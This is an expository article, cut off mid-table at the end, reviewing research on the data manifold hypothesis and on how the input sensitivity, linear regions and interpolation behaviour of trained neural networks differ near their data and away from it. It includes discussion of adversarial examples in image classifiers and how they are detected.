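# How sensitive trained neural networks are on and off the data manifold

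## What are the data manifold and the sensitivity of a network to its input?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which are set by training so that it gives the right outputs on a collection of examples. Its sensitivity at an input is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Real inputs, such as photographs, are assumed to lie on or near a thin, curved part of the space of all possible inputs, called the data manifold. Because training examples come only from the data manifold, they constrain the network there, while its behaviour elsewhere depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure.

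### Inputs as points in a space

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, is a point in 150,528 dimensions. In general, an input of $d$ numbers is a point in $\mathbb{R}^d$, and $d$ is called the ambient dimension.

Almost every point in pixel space looks like static. Images that mean something to a person vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. In *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, Tiwari and Konidaris illustrate this with a collection of painted faces. Each image has about three million values, but the faces differ mainly in painting style, nose and jaw shape, clothing and background. A straight line through pixel space from one face to another passes through images that are not faces, but a path that changes the nose, then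 the jaw, then the style can pass through faces only.

The manifold hypothesis is that high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension $m$. A manifold is a smooth object that looks flat close up, like a curve ($m=1$) or the surface of a ball ($m=2$). Its intrinsic dimension $m$ is the number of coordinates needed to describe any small patch of it.

### Measured intrinsic dimensions

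The best-known measurements for images come from Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They used a method based on nearest neighbours. If data fill an $m$-dimensional patch evenly, the number of examples within distance $r$ of a given example grows like $r^m$, so the spacing of the neighbours carries information about $m$. Write $r_j$ for the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. The estimate $\hat m$ at $x$ is then one divided by the average logarithm of $r_k/r_j$ over the $k-1$ nearer neighbours:

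$$\frac{1}{\hat m} = \frac{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_{k-1})}{k-1}.$$

In high dimensions the nearest neighbours all sit at nearly the same distance, the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. Pope and colleagues combined these values over each dataset, for $k$ between 3 and 20:

| Dataset | Ambient dimension | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 |
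| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet (photographs in many categories) | 150,528 | 26–43 |

In a test on dog pictures from an image generator with only ten free input values, the method's estimates of dimension settled near ten.

The nearest-neighbour method does worse, though, when the dimension is larger than ten. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, built two types of artificial image with exactly 100 factors of variation. The nearest-neighbour method put the dimension between 34 and 40, while their own estimator gave 100 for one type and 98 for the other. Their estimator uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. When an image has a very small amount of noise, the model's correction points almost straight back to the manifold. Many corrections around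 one image therefore span the directions that leave the manifold, and subtracting the number of those directions from $d$ gives $m$. On MNIST, this estimator gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, whereas the nearest-neighbour method gave 13 or 14 on the same dataset. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, also used diffusion models and estimated average dimensions of about 130 for MNIST and 170 for a similar set of clothing images. However, their figures depend heavily on the architecture of the diffusion model, so they are not definitive.

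The nearest-neighbour estimates are best read as lower bounds, and probably loose ones. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the underestimate grows drastically as the true dimension rises. The paper also finds that the usual estimates rise across the early layers of both image and language models. A typical layer can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, so it cannot raise the dimension of the data passing through it. The estimators must therefore be tracking something other than intrinsic dimension in those layers, which makes comparisons between layers unreliable too.

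Even the high figures leave MNIST with at least four times as many directions off the manifold as along it.

### Where the single smooth surface fails

Real inputs are noisy. A camera sensor, for example, adds random variation to every pixel, so photographs are scattered around any surface rather than exactly on it. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) treats this scatter as a thickness of the manifold, and in its analysis the thickness adds a term to the quantity used to estimate the dimension.

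There is also good reason to doubt that the surface is connected. One can bend any handwritten 2 into any other 2 without passing through a non-digit, but the way from a 2 to an 8 probably goes through shapes that are neither. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, using generators that continuously transform a connected cloud of random noise into images and so cannot produce a disconnected set. If the data come in separate pieces, one generator per class should beat a single generator for everything, given the same amount of computation. It did on four of five datasets, the exception being CIFAR-100, which has few images per class. On MNIST, the error score for sample quality fell from 19.1 to 13.5, while splitting the data by random labels raised it to 23.7, so the extra parameters don't explain the improvement.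 Estimated dimensions also differed between classes in most of the datasets, and Brown and colleagues prefer to describe the data as a union of manifolds.

The dimension can also change with the scale of observation. Kamkari and colleagues give the example of a doughnut's surface, which is two-dimensional up close but looks like a one-dimensional loop from far away.

The most serious challenge comes from Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*. They trained a network to estimate the probability density of greyscale ImageNet images at 64 by 64 pixels (4,096 dimensions), then measured how many directions around each image remain probable at a given noise level. Over a wide range of noise levels, they found almost every value from near zero to near 4,096. Pictures of a small object on a blank background had few probable directions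 around them, while pictures full of dense texture had nearly 4,096. Pixel values come in 256 steps, which makes the estimates less precise at the finest scales, but the spread also appears at much larger scales.

This also weakens a common argument for the hypothesis. The number of examples needed to learn a manifold grows exponentially with its dimension, so the success of networks on modest datasets suggests that the dimension is small. Guth and colleagues consider their measured dimensions too high to explain this success. Natural images are still rare. They estimate that about $10^{5{,}180}$ of the $10^{9{,}860}$ possible images at this resolution are natural. But a set can be rare without being thin in most directions, and for a photograph of gravel, "off the manifold" may mean little at small scales. The manifold is a useful approximation, but its accuracy varies from image to image.

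### Tangent and normal directions

The tangent directions at a point $x$ on a manifold are the velocities of smooth curves that pass through $x$ and stay on the manifold. They form the tangent space, which has $m$ dimensions and is the best flat approximation to the manifold at $x$ (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators under the Manifold*). The remaining $d-m$ dimensions, at right angles to the tangent space, form the normal space.

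On a sphere of radius 1, the tangent space at the north pole is the horizontal plane that touches the sphere there, and the normal direction is straight up. A step of length 0.1 straight up ends 0.1 away from the surface, while a horizontal step of the same length ends only about 0.005 away. Tangent directions are said to stay on the manifold to first order because this smaller gap grows with the square of the step length.

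Write $P$ for the matrix that projects onto the tangent space. If the columns of a $d \times m$ matrix $B$ are tangent vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, then $P = BB^\top$. The matrix $I-P$ projects onto the normal space, and any small change $v$ of the input splits into two perpendicular parts:

$$v = Pv + (I-P)v.$$

At the ball's north pole, $P$ keeps the two horizontal coordinates and sets the vertical one to zero. Nobody has a formula for the manifold of photographs, so researchers have to estimate $P$ from the data.

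Random noise is mostly normal to the manifold. If every coordinate receives independent noise of variance $\varepsilon$, the noise has expected squared length $\varepsilon d$, of which $\varepsilon m$ is tangent and $\varepsilon(d-m)$ is normal. Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of $m$ for ImageNet gives a tangent share of 43 in 150,528, or about 0.03 percent. The largest diffusion-based estimate for MNIST gives about 19 percent.

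### The input Jacobian

Let $f$ be a network with $d$ inputs and $n$ outputs. Its input Jacobian $J(x)$ is the $n \times d$ matrix whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input coordinate $j$. With a single output it has one row, the input gradient. For a small change $\Delta$ of the input,

$$f(x+\Delta) - f(x) \approx J(x)\,\Delta.$$

The size of the right-hand side depends on the direction of $\Delta$. To get one number for the sensitivity at $x$, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, average over random directions. Take $\Delta$ to be Gaussian noise, independent across coordinates, with mean zero and variance $\varepsilon$. Then

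$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\Delta\|^2 = \sum_i \sum_{j,k} J_{ij}J_{ik}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j\Delta_k] = \varepsilon\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}^2 = \varepsilon\,\|J\|_F^2.$$

The middle step works because $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j\Delta_k]$ equals $\varepsilon$ when $j=k$ and zero otherwise. The Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J$. So when small noise of variance $\varepsilon$ is added to each input coordinate, the expected squared change in the output is about $\varepsilon\|J\|_F^2$.

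At a data point this total splits along the same lines as the input change:

$$\|J\|_F^2 = \|JP\|_F^2 + \|J(I-P)\|_F^2.$$

The cross terms vanish because $P(I-P)=0$. The first term on the right is the sensitivity to realistic changes of the input, and the second is the sensitivity to changes that leave the manifold. The second term can be much larger than the first even if the network is no more sensitive in a typical normal direction than in a typical tangent one, because there are usually many more normal directions.

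### Linear regions, logits and probabilities

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network alternates affine maps (multiply by a matrix, add a constant vector) with this operation. For any input, each unit is either on (it passes its value through) or off (it outputs zero). While this pattern stays the same, the network is a single affine function $f(x) = Ax + b$, and its Jacobian is the constant matrix $A$. Input space divides into linear regions, one for each pattern that occurs, and the Jacobian changes only at the boundaries between them. The noise formula holds exactly if the noise does not carry the input across a boundary.

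Novak and colleagues also measure sensitivity by recording the units' on-off pattern at closely spaced points along a path and counting how often it changes, which indicates roughly how much the function bends. Each change marks a boundary, and Tiwari and Konidaris study how densely these boundaries cut the data manifold. That density depends on the projection of each unit's gradient onto the manifold's tangent space. A boundary that never meets the manifold has no effect on real inputs, even if it changes the function a lot elsewhere.

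In a classifier the affine description applies to the logits, the raw scores $f_1,\dots,f_n$ that the last layer assigns to the classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_i = e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$, and the two have different Jacobians. With two classes, the gradient of $p_1$ is

$$\nabla p_1 = p_1(1-p_1)\,\nabla(f_1-f_2).$$

The factor in front is 0.25 when $p_1 = 0.5$ and about 0.001 when $p_1 = 0.999$. The sensitivity of the probabilities can therefore differ 250-fold between two inputs with equally steep logits, only because the network is more confident about one of them. Novak and colleagues measured the sensitivity of probabilities after finding that the logit version predicted test performance less well. That choice is reasonable for their purpose, but it means a low value near training examples may reflect high confidence rather than flat logits.

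### Two meanings of "off-manifold sensitivity"

Suppose that inputs have three coordinates $(x,y,z)$ and all the data lie on the plane $z=0$. The correct output is $x$, and training has produced the function

$$f(x,y,z) = x + 5z.$$

Suppose the data lie on the plane $z=0$ in three-dimensional space, the target is $x$, and a network computes $x+5z$. The network makes no errors on the data, but a coefficient of 0 or −40 on $z$ would fit equally well, since $z$ is zero in every example. The tangent directions are $x$ and $y$, and the normal direction is $z$. The gradient is $(1,0,5)$, so the network is five times as sensitive to a step off the plane along $z$ as to a step along $x$. If independent, zero-mean noise of variance $\varepsilon$ is added to each coordinate, the expected squared change in the output is $26\varepsilon$, of which $25\varepsilon$ comes from $z$.

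People who call a network "sensitive off the manifold" may mean either of two things. They may mean that it is sensitive at an off-manifold point, such as one with $z=3$, to changes in whatever direction. Or they may mean that it is sensitive at a real data point, with $z=0$, in a normal direction. Small ReLU networks can realise every combination of the two. All four functions below equal $x$ on the data:

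| Function | Slope along $z$ at a data point | Sensitivity $\|J\|_F$ at a point with $z=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x + 5z$ | 5 | 5.1 |
| $x + 5z$, with $z$ cut off at −1 and 1 | 5 | 1 |
| $x + 5\max(0, \lvert z\rvert - 1)$ | 0 | 5.1 |

The third function is steep as one leaves the plane and then levels off. The fourth is flat in the normal direction around the data and becomes steep only at a distance of 1. Evidence of sensitivity in the normal directions at data points is therefore not evidence of sensitivity far from the manifold, or the reverse. Measuring gradients at random points of input space, or halfway between two photographs, does not by itself show how sensitive a network is in the normal directions at a photograph. Projecting the gradient at real photographs onto the normal space measures that sensitivity but reveals little about inputs far away. In a ReLU network,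 the two kinds of sensitivity are linked only inside the linear region that contains the data point, where the Jacobian is the same on the manifold and just off it.

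## Are trained networks flatter near their data than elsewhere?

A trained classifier's probabilities change much less around its training images than between them. The boundaries between linear regions also tend to be sparser around real inputs, at least after long training. It is less clear whether the logits are also flatter there. These comparisons between data points and off-manifold points add up sensitivity over all directions.

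### Sensitivity along closed paths

The best-known experiment is by Novak and colleagues. They trained a ReLU network with 20 layers of 200 units on MNIST until it classified every training digit correctly. Then they moved the input along closed paths through pixel space and measured the sensitivity on the way. They did this for 128 training runs and averaged the results. There were three kinds of path:

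- an ellipse through three training digits of different classes
- an ellipse through three training digits of the same class
- a random ellipse around the origin, with two noise vectors as its axes, which is extremely unlikely to pass near any digit

To draw an ellipse through digits $a$, $b$ and $c$, they mapped the three images to the corners of an equilateral triangle, drew the circle through the corners and mapped the circle back to pixel space. Halfway between $b$ and $c$, the input is then

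$$\tfrac{2}{3}b + \tfrac{2}{3}c - \tfrac{1}{3}a,$$

which looks like two digits on top of each other with a faint negative of the third.

Along each path, they recorded the norm of the Jacobian of the output probabilities and the density of transitions, the points where a hidden unit switches on or off. Both measures dropped sharply near the training digits and rose between them, and they were higher between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class. Both stayed roughly constant along the random ellipses.

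We learn little about networks from the flat profile, because the average over enough random ellipses is flat for any network, trained or not. A point on a random ellipse is $u\cos\theta + v\sin\theta$, where $u$ and $v$ are independent Gaussian noise. Because $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$, this point has the same distribution at every angle $\theta$. The dips on the other ellipses are more informative, because those ellipses always pass through training digits at the same three angles.

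Novak and colleagues explain the difference between same-class and different-class paths by distance from the manifold. A blend of two 2s looks more like a digit than a blend of a 2 and an 8 does. They add that this need not hold for more complex images. But there is another explanation. Any accurate classifier has to lower the probability of "2" from nearly 1 to nearly 0 somewhere between a 2 and an 8, so it must be steep somewhere on that stretch. Between two 2s it has no such change to make. The comparison can't separate leaving the manifold from crossing a border between classes. (How the loss behaves between two images is a matter for the next section.)

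They also drew the boundaries where units in the last hidden layer switch, on a flat slice through three training images. The network they used here had 15 layers of 300 units, and its training images included shifted, flipped and rotated copies. After training, the boundaries were much denser in some parts of the slice than in others and ran in preferred directions. The three training images lay in areas with few boundaries.

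The Jacobian norm at a digit covers all 784 directions, so a low norm also limits sensitivity in directions normal to the data manifold. The probabilities' sensitivity to a normal step at a digit is therefore lower than their total sensitivity, over all directions, at a point between digits.

### Softmax saturation

The main objection is that the dips in the Jacobian norm may only reflect confidence. Suppose there are two classes, and the logit that separates them falls in a straight line from +10 at one training image to −10 at another. If $t$ runs from 0 to 1 along the way, the logit is $10 - 20t$, and the probability $p$ of the first class has slope $20\,p(1-p)$ in absolute value:

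| Position $t$ | Logit | Probability | Slope of logit | Slope of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.99995 | 20 | 0.0009 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.993 | 20 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.75 | −5 | 0.007 | 20 | 0.13 |
| 1 | −10 | 0.00005 | 20 | 0.0009 |

The slopes here are absolute values. The probability is about 5,500 times as steep in the middle as at the ends, although the logit is equally steep everywhere. A plot of the probability's slope would have deep dips at both training images, much like the plots from the ellipses.

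An appendix by Novak and colleagues makes the objection stronger. There they assume that the logits have gradients of about the same size for every class and at every input. It follows that the gradient of the correct class's probability $p$ has a size of roughly

$$\text{constant} \times p(1-p),$$

with the constant uncertain by a factor of at most $\sqrt{2}$. They checked this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the measured gradients followed the predicted curve closely. So among real images, differences in confidence account for most of the differences in sensitivity, with no need for the logits to be flatter at some images than at others. The check did not include off-manifold points, and along the ellipses they plotted only the probability version of the Jacobian. The dips in that version are therefore weak evidence that the logits flatten near the data.

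Saturation can't explain the dips in transition density near the training digits, because hidden units switch before the softmax is applied, so something besides confidence must differ there. But transitions measure changes in slope, not how steep the slope is. The function $f(x) = 1000x$ is very steep and has a single linear region. The transition counts are therefore evidence that the network is closer to linear near its training data, which is a weaker claim than that it is flatter there.

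### Where the boundaries are before training

Boundaries are not spread evenly even in an untrained network. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, calculated how often the units of a network with random Gaussian weights switch along a line. For a single input number $t$, with the usual scaling of the weights and biases of variance $\sigma_b^2$, the expected number of switches per unit of length for one unit in layer $\ell$ approaches

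$$\rho_\ell(t) = \frac{\sqrt{2\ell}\,\sigma_b}{\pi\,(2t^2 + \ell\sigma_b^2)}$$

as the layers get wider. The density is highest at the origin and falls with distance from it. With many inputs, the density of boundaries also depends only on the distance from the origin.

This matters for any comparison along straight lines. When the biases are negligible, the formula for the switching rate reduces to the angle that the path sweeps out, as seen from the origin, divided by $\pi$. On the straight line between two inputs of equal length at right angles to each other, the angle changes twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends, because the midpoint is nearer to the origin. An untrained network therefore has twice as many switches per unit of length at the midpoint as at the ends. A researcher who looked only at the trained network could mistake this for an effect of training.

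The ellipses mostly avoid the problem. Novak and colleagues scaled all images to the same length and used networks without biases. If the three digits are also about equally similar to one another, every point on an ellipse is about equally far from the origin, and the expected density before training is nearly constant around the ellipse.

Özkan and Hirsch addressed the problem by counting switches on the same segments before and after training. They used the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, a small table with two classes, and drew the segments between held-out examples. Before training, the formula predicted the counts accurately. Training then lowered the counts on segments within a class and raised them on segments between classes. This supports the contrast between same-class and different-class paths, with a better baseline. The result fits an explanation based on class borders at least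 as well as one based on distance from the manifold.

### Evidence that conflicts

Convolutional networks do not always lose boundaries near their training images. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, trained two of them on CIFAR-10, the 8-layer VGG8 and the 18-layer ResNet18. For each of 1,024 training images they made eight copies, shifted by four pixels in different directions, and joined the copies into a loop. Shifting a photograph slightly gives another realistic photograph, so the loop stays close to the manifold. An algorithm that jumps from one boundary to the next then found practically every linear region along it. On most loops there were more regions after training than before:

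| Training | VGG8: loops with more regions after training | ResNet18: loops with more regions after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 79% |
| Correct labels, with shifted and flipped copies | 100% | 99% |
| All labels random | 96% | 94% |

This contradicts the idea that training simply clears the boundaries away from the data. It is consistent with the ellipse experiment, which compared places within a trained network, because density could rise around the photographs and rise even more elsewhere. Gamba and colleagues also tried loops through random noise and found nearly uniform densities there, which they interpret as agreeing with Novak and colleagues. But some uniformity is to be expected, because loops through noise are statistically interchangeable, as are the angles on a random ellipse.

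Their more damaging result is that the number of regions along a loop is only weakly related to how strongly the function bends there. They measured how far each logit departs from a straight line along the loop and added this up over the whole loop. The rank correlation between this total and the number of regions ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Training on random labels made the departures larger in both networks, but it lowered the number of regions in VGG8 and raised it in ResNet18. Neighbouring regions can have almost the same affine function, so crossing many boundaries may hardly change the slope. However, all these loops lay near training images, and the contrast between data and off-manifold points may be large enough to appear in region counts.

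Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, report results that seem to support both answers. They trained small networks to tell 0s from 4s in images of only 6 by 6 pixels. Every two epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they calculated an upper limit on the number of linear regions in a small ball around each of 1,000 training images, 1,000 test images and two sets of random images. The limits fell in the first few epochs and then rose again. They write in the abstract that the boundaries move away from the training data, but also that balls around training images contain more regions than balls around arbitrary points.

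There are two reasons to give the second observation little weight. First, the method counts the $C$ units that might switch inside the ball and sets the limit at $2^C$, so each extra unit doubles the limit even if it never switches. Second, the random images may simply be further from the origin than the digits, and boundaries are sparser there even in an untrained network. One set of random images had pixel values drawn from the whole range between black and white, whereas a digit is mostly black.

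Tiwari and Konidaris come closest to following the manifold itself. They used an image generator to make a chain of 100 painted faces that gradually changes one face into another, and compared it with the straight line through pixel space between the same two faces. The density of linear regions was significantly lower along the chain. But they had trained the network on random labels, so the difference can't come from a match between the labels and the shape of the manifold. Part of it may have existed before training, because points on a straight line between two images are, on average, nearer to the origin than the images themselves.

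### Late in training, boundaries move away

The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked the density of boundaries over very long training runs. Around a given input, they took short steps forward and backward along several random orthogonal directions. In each layer, they counted the units that were on at some of these points and off at others, a count they call the local complexity. Random directions in pixel space are mostly normal to the manifold, so around a photograph the count mainly reflects how the network bends as the input leaves the manifold.

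The local complexity around data points fell, then rose, then fell again. In a small network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, the final fall began after roughly 10,000 training steps, long after the network had fitted its training data. Exact drawings of the boundaries on a slice through three training images show that many had gathered along the border between classes. Over the same period, the network became more resistant to adversarial examples.

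Gamba and colleagues may have stopped training too early to see the later drop in density around the data. They stopped training with correct labels once the average loss on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.19, and training with random labels once training accuracy reached 100%. In the runs of Humayun and colleagues, the density around the data was often still high at that stage. The fall and rise that Zhu and colleagues saw within 20 epochs would match the first two phases. None of these groups tested this explanation by training the same networks for longer, so it remains a guess.

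A theoretical link between boundaries and slopes comes from Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. Their version of local complexity adds a little random noise to the biases, which shifts the boundaries slightly, and takes the average density of boundaries over the data distribution. It is approximately

$$\mathrm{LC} \approx \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\nabla z_i(x)\|\;\rho_i(z_i(x))\,\big].$$

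Here $z_i(x)$ is the value that unit $i$ compares with its threshold, and $\rho_i$ is the probability density of the noisy threshold. The sum leaves out units that have no effect on the output at $x$. A unit contributes a lot if it is close to switching and $z_i(x)$ changes quickly with the input.

Patel and Montúfar then prove a bound on the average size of the network's input gradient over the data, which they call the total variation (TV). Leaving out correction terms that are often small,

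$$\mathrm{TV} \le \frac{\max_\ell C_\ell}{L\,c}\;\mathrm{LC},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $c$ is a constant that depends on the noise, and $C_\ell$ is the steepest that the rest of the network can be after layer $\ell$. If there are few boundaries near the data and the later layers are not too steep, the network has to be fairly flat there. But the bound is loose when the later layers are steep, and their steepness can change during training.

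In Patel and Montúfar's MNIST experiment, a four-layer network's local complexity and total variation both dropped late in training, while its resistance to adversarial examples rose. Total variation uses the gradient of the network function without a softmax, so saturation is not an obvious explanation for the drop. This is some of the better evidence that slopes near the data become smaller, but the experiment compares early with late training and includes no off-manifold points. Patel and Montúfar also found settings in which local complexity and total variation are related in a more complicated way.

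They also show that the effect depends on how much training changes the weights. In a network with one hidden layer, if the weights barely move from their starting values, the local complexity barely changes. Stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights small, typically led to lower local complexity in their experiments.

### Training points and test points

The ellipses of Novak and colleagues pass through training digits, which the network had already learned to classify perfectly. The dips in sensitivity could therefore be small flat spots around memorised examples, with the rest of the manifold as steep as anywhere else. Ruling this out requires inputs that the network was not trained on.

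Özkan and Hirsch's held-out segments provide the most direct test. Neither end of a segment was in the training data, and the counts still fell within classes. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the limits around test images fell and rose much as they did around training images. Both experiments are small.

Novak and colleagues studied many more networks, though for a different comparison. They trained thousands of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, kept those with 100% training accuracy, and compared the average Jacobian norm at test images with the generalization gap, the amount by which accuracy drops from training images to test images. Networks with a lower norm tended to have a smaller gap. Pairs of networks that differed in one respect followed the same pattern. Training on random labels raised the norm at test images, while augmenting the data with shifted and mirrored copies lowered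 it.

Fitting every training image is thus not enough to make a network insensitive at new images. It also matters whether the labels follow a pattern that carries over from one image to the next. Saturation complicates this result too, because a network that generalizes badly is probably less confident on many test images, which alone would make its probabilities steeper there. The number of transitions did not predict the gap across networks of different sizes, since larger networks have more units that can switch.

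### Convolutional networks and transformers

The newest studies, by Patel and Montúfar and by Özkan and Hirsch, focus on fully connected networks. The broadest evidence for other architectures still comes from Humayun and colleagues, who saw the fall, rise and second fall clearly in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 began to resist adversarial examples after about 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on them as on ordinary test images.

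However, Humayun and colleagues had removed batch normalization from that network. Batch normalization, which a standard ResNet18 includes, rescales the values inside a network using the average and spread of each batch of examples. With batch normalization, they did not observe the late improvement. The late movement of boundaries may therefore be uncommon in image classifiers trained the usual way.

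They also studied two transformers, the architecture behind current language models. One learned modular addition, and the other, with 12 layers, learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. In the first, boundaries moved away from the data as the network began to generalize. In the second, the final fall in local complexity started before test accuracy peaked and continued while the model became more robust to small changes in its token embeddings, the vectors that represent its input text. The transformer that learned addition uses GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, so it has no exact linear regions. For this model, the count is only the number of units that change sign near an input, and each sign change bends the function gradually.

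## What does a network do between two training examples?

An image classifier usually gives the same answer all along a straight line between two photographs of the same class, but its confidence often dips partway. A path that deviates slightly from the line can avoid the dip. Between photographs of different classes, the answer has to change somewhere, but we can't infer from low sensitivity near the data whether it changes suddenly or gradually.

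### The loss along a straight line

The simplest interpolation path from an image $A$ to an image $C$ is the straight line of blends $(1-t)A + tC$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) measured the loss along such lines in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used 5,000 pairs of validation images (photographs held back from training), with both images in a pair from the same class. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to that class, so it is 0 at full confidence and 2.3 at $p = 0.1$.

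Another 5,000 lines ran from a real image to an adversarial example. One, for instance, joined a real photograph of a golf ball to a photograph of a revolver that had been altered slightly until GoogLeNet classified it as a golf ball.

| Ends of the line | Highest loss on the line, mean | Median | Rise above the worse end, mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two real images | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
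| Real image and adversarial example | 5.82 | 5.99 | 5.19 | 5.30 |

The median peak loss of 1.79 corresponds to a probability of about 0.17, but much of that loss is already present at the ends of the line. Subtracting the mean rise from the mean peak gives an average loss of 1.27 at the worse of the two images, which is more than half of the peak. The median rise of 0.47 lowers the probability by only a little over a third, while the median rise on the lines to adversarial examples lowers it by a factor of 200.

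Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found the same contrast in ResNet-50. Over 1,000 pairs, the median confidence fell almost to zero between a real image and an image of another class that they had altered to receive the same label.

This may not be peculiar to adversarial examples, because the comparison changes two things at once. The altered revolver is adversarial, and it still looks like a revolver. Halfway along the line, the input is half golf ball and half revolver, with the alteration at half strength, so a network could reasonably give "golf ball" a low probability there.

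On most straight lines between two images of the same class, the network gives that class the highest probability at every point. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports this for 89% of the lines between correctly classified test images of ships. Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, found it for 19 of 25 pairs with a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. These results are compatible with the barriers in GoogLeNet, because a class can have the highest probability among 1,000 classes even when that probability is well below one half.

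A blend of images from one class is less likely to stay in that class when it combines more images. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) found that, in an older ImageNet network, a random blend of two images from the same class had about an 80% chance of staying in the class, while blends of five or more usually left it.

### A small detour around the barrier

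To get around a barrier, Vrabel and colleagues took the blend $B$ with the highest loss and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until the loss was low. They allowed only changes at right angles to the line and penalized large or grainy ones. The corrected image $B'$ looks almost the same as $B$, since the largest pixel change was 1–5% of the largest pixel value in the image. For pairs of real images that GoogLeNet classified with near certainty, the path from $A$ to $B'$ to $C$ had a loss below 0.001 everywhere, which means a probability above 0.999. When one end was an adversarial example, one correction left smaller barriers, so they repeated the procedure on each half of the path.

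A barely visible correction at $B$ moves the probability from low to almost 1. If a blend of two photographs lies off the manifold, this is direct evidence of high sensitivity there. But changes of similar size can also make a network misclassify a real photograph, so the correction does not show that the network is more sensitive at blends than at photographs.

Bent paths of this kind seem to exist between almost any two inputs that get the same answer. Fawzi and colleagues looked for them between 1,000 pairs of inputs in each of three settings and always found one. In one setting, the second input was random noise that they had altered so the network gave it the right label. Gu and Borovykh found a bent path for each of the six pairs that a straight line did not join. When they blended the network's internal values instead of pixels, straight lines joined only 14 of the 25 pairs in an early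 layer but all 25 in the last layer.

### Paths of constant confidence

The end of a path need not look anything like its beginning. Balasubramanian and colleagues start from a source image, such as a goose, and move it towards a target image, such as a Scottish terrier, without letting the network's confidence in "goose" drop. Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for "goose" at the current image.
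2. Take the difference between the target and the current image, remove the part parallel to the gradient, and move a little way along what is left. To first order, this leaves the confidence unchanged.
3. Take a small step against the gradient, to make up for any confidence lost because the function is curved.

The algorithm ends at an image that looks like the terrier but that the network still classifies as a goose. It was tested on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five targets each. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the final images differed from their targets by a root-mean-square of 0.008 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network's confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the source to the final image, averaging 0.96. For a transformer trained on the same data as the ResNet-50, the average was 0.94.

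Such paths are possible because the input has many dimensions. Holding one output constant rules out one of $d$ directions, leaving $d-1$. In a ReLU network the gradient is constant within each linear region, so a line that crosses $n$ regions typically has about $d-n$ directions at right angles to all the gradients along it. With 150,528 pixel values, many directions remain unless the line crosses a very large number of regions.

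If the network classifies the real terrier correctly, its answer must change between the final image and the real photograph, which hardly anyone could tell apart. Extending the straight line slightly past the final image also made the confidence collapse. So the output along these lines is constant for almost the whole distance and then changes very fast. These lines are not typical, though, because the algorithm chose the end point to keep the output constant along them.

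### Detecting adversarial examples by their barriers

Vrabel and colleagues use the difference in barrier height to detect adversarial images. For each class, they store a reference image that the network classifies with low loss. They then measure the loss along the line from a new image to the reference image of its predicted class. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares this loss curve and the network's sorted logits with those of known real and adversarial images.

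They tested the detector on VGG-16, a convolutional network, with attacks of different strength. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for a small change that produces a wrong answer. The table gives the detection accuracy in percent, next to the best of five other detectors:

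| Attack | CIFAR-10, barrier detector | CIFAR-10, best other | CIFAR-100, barrier detector | CIFAR-100, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
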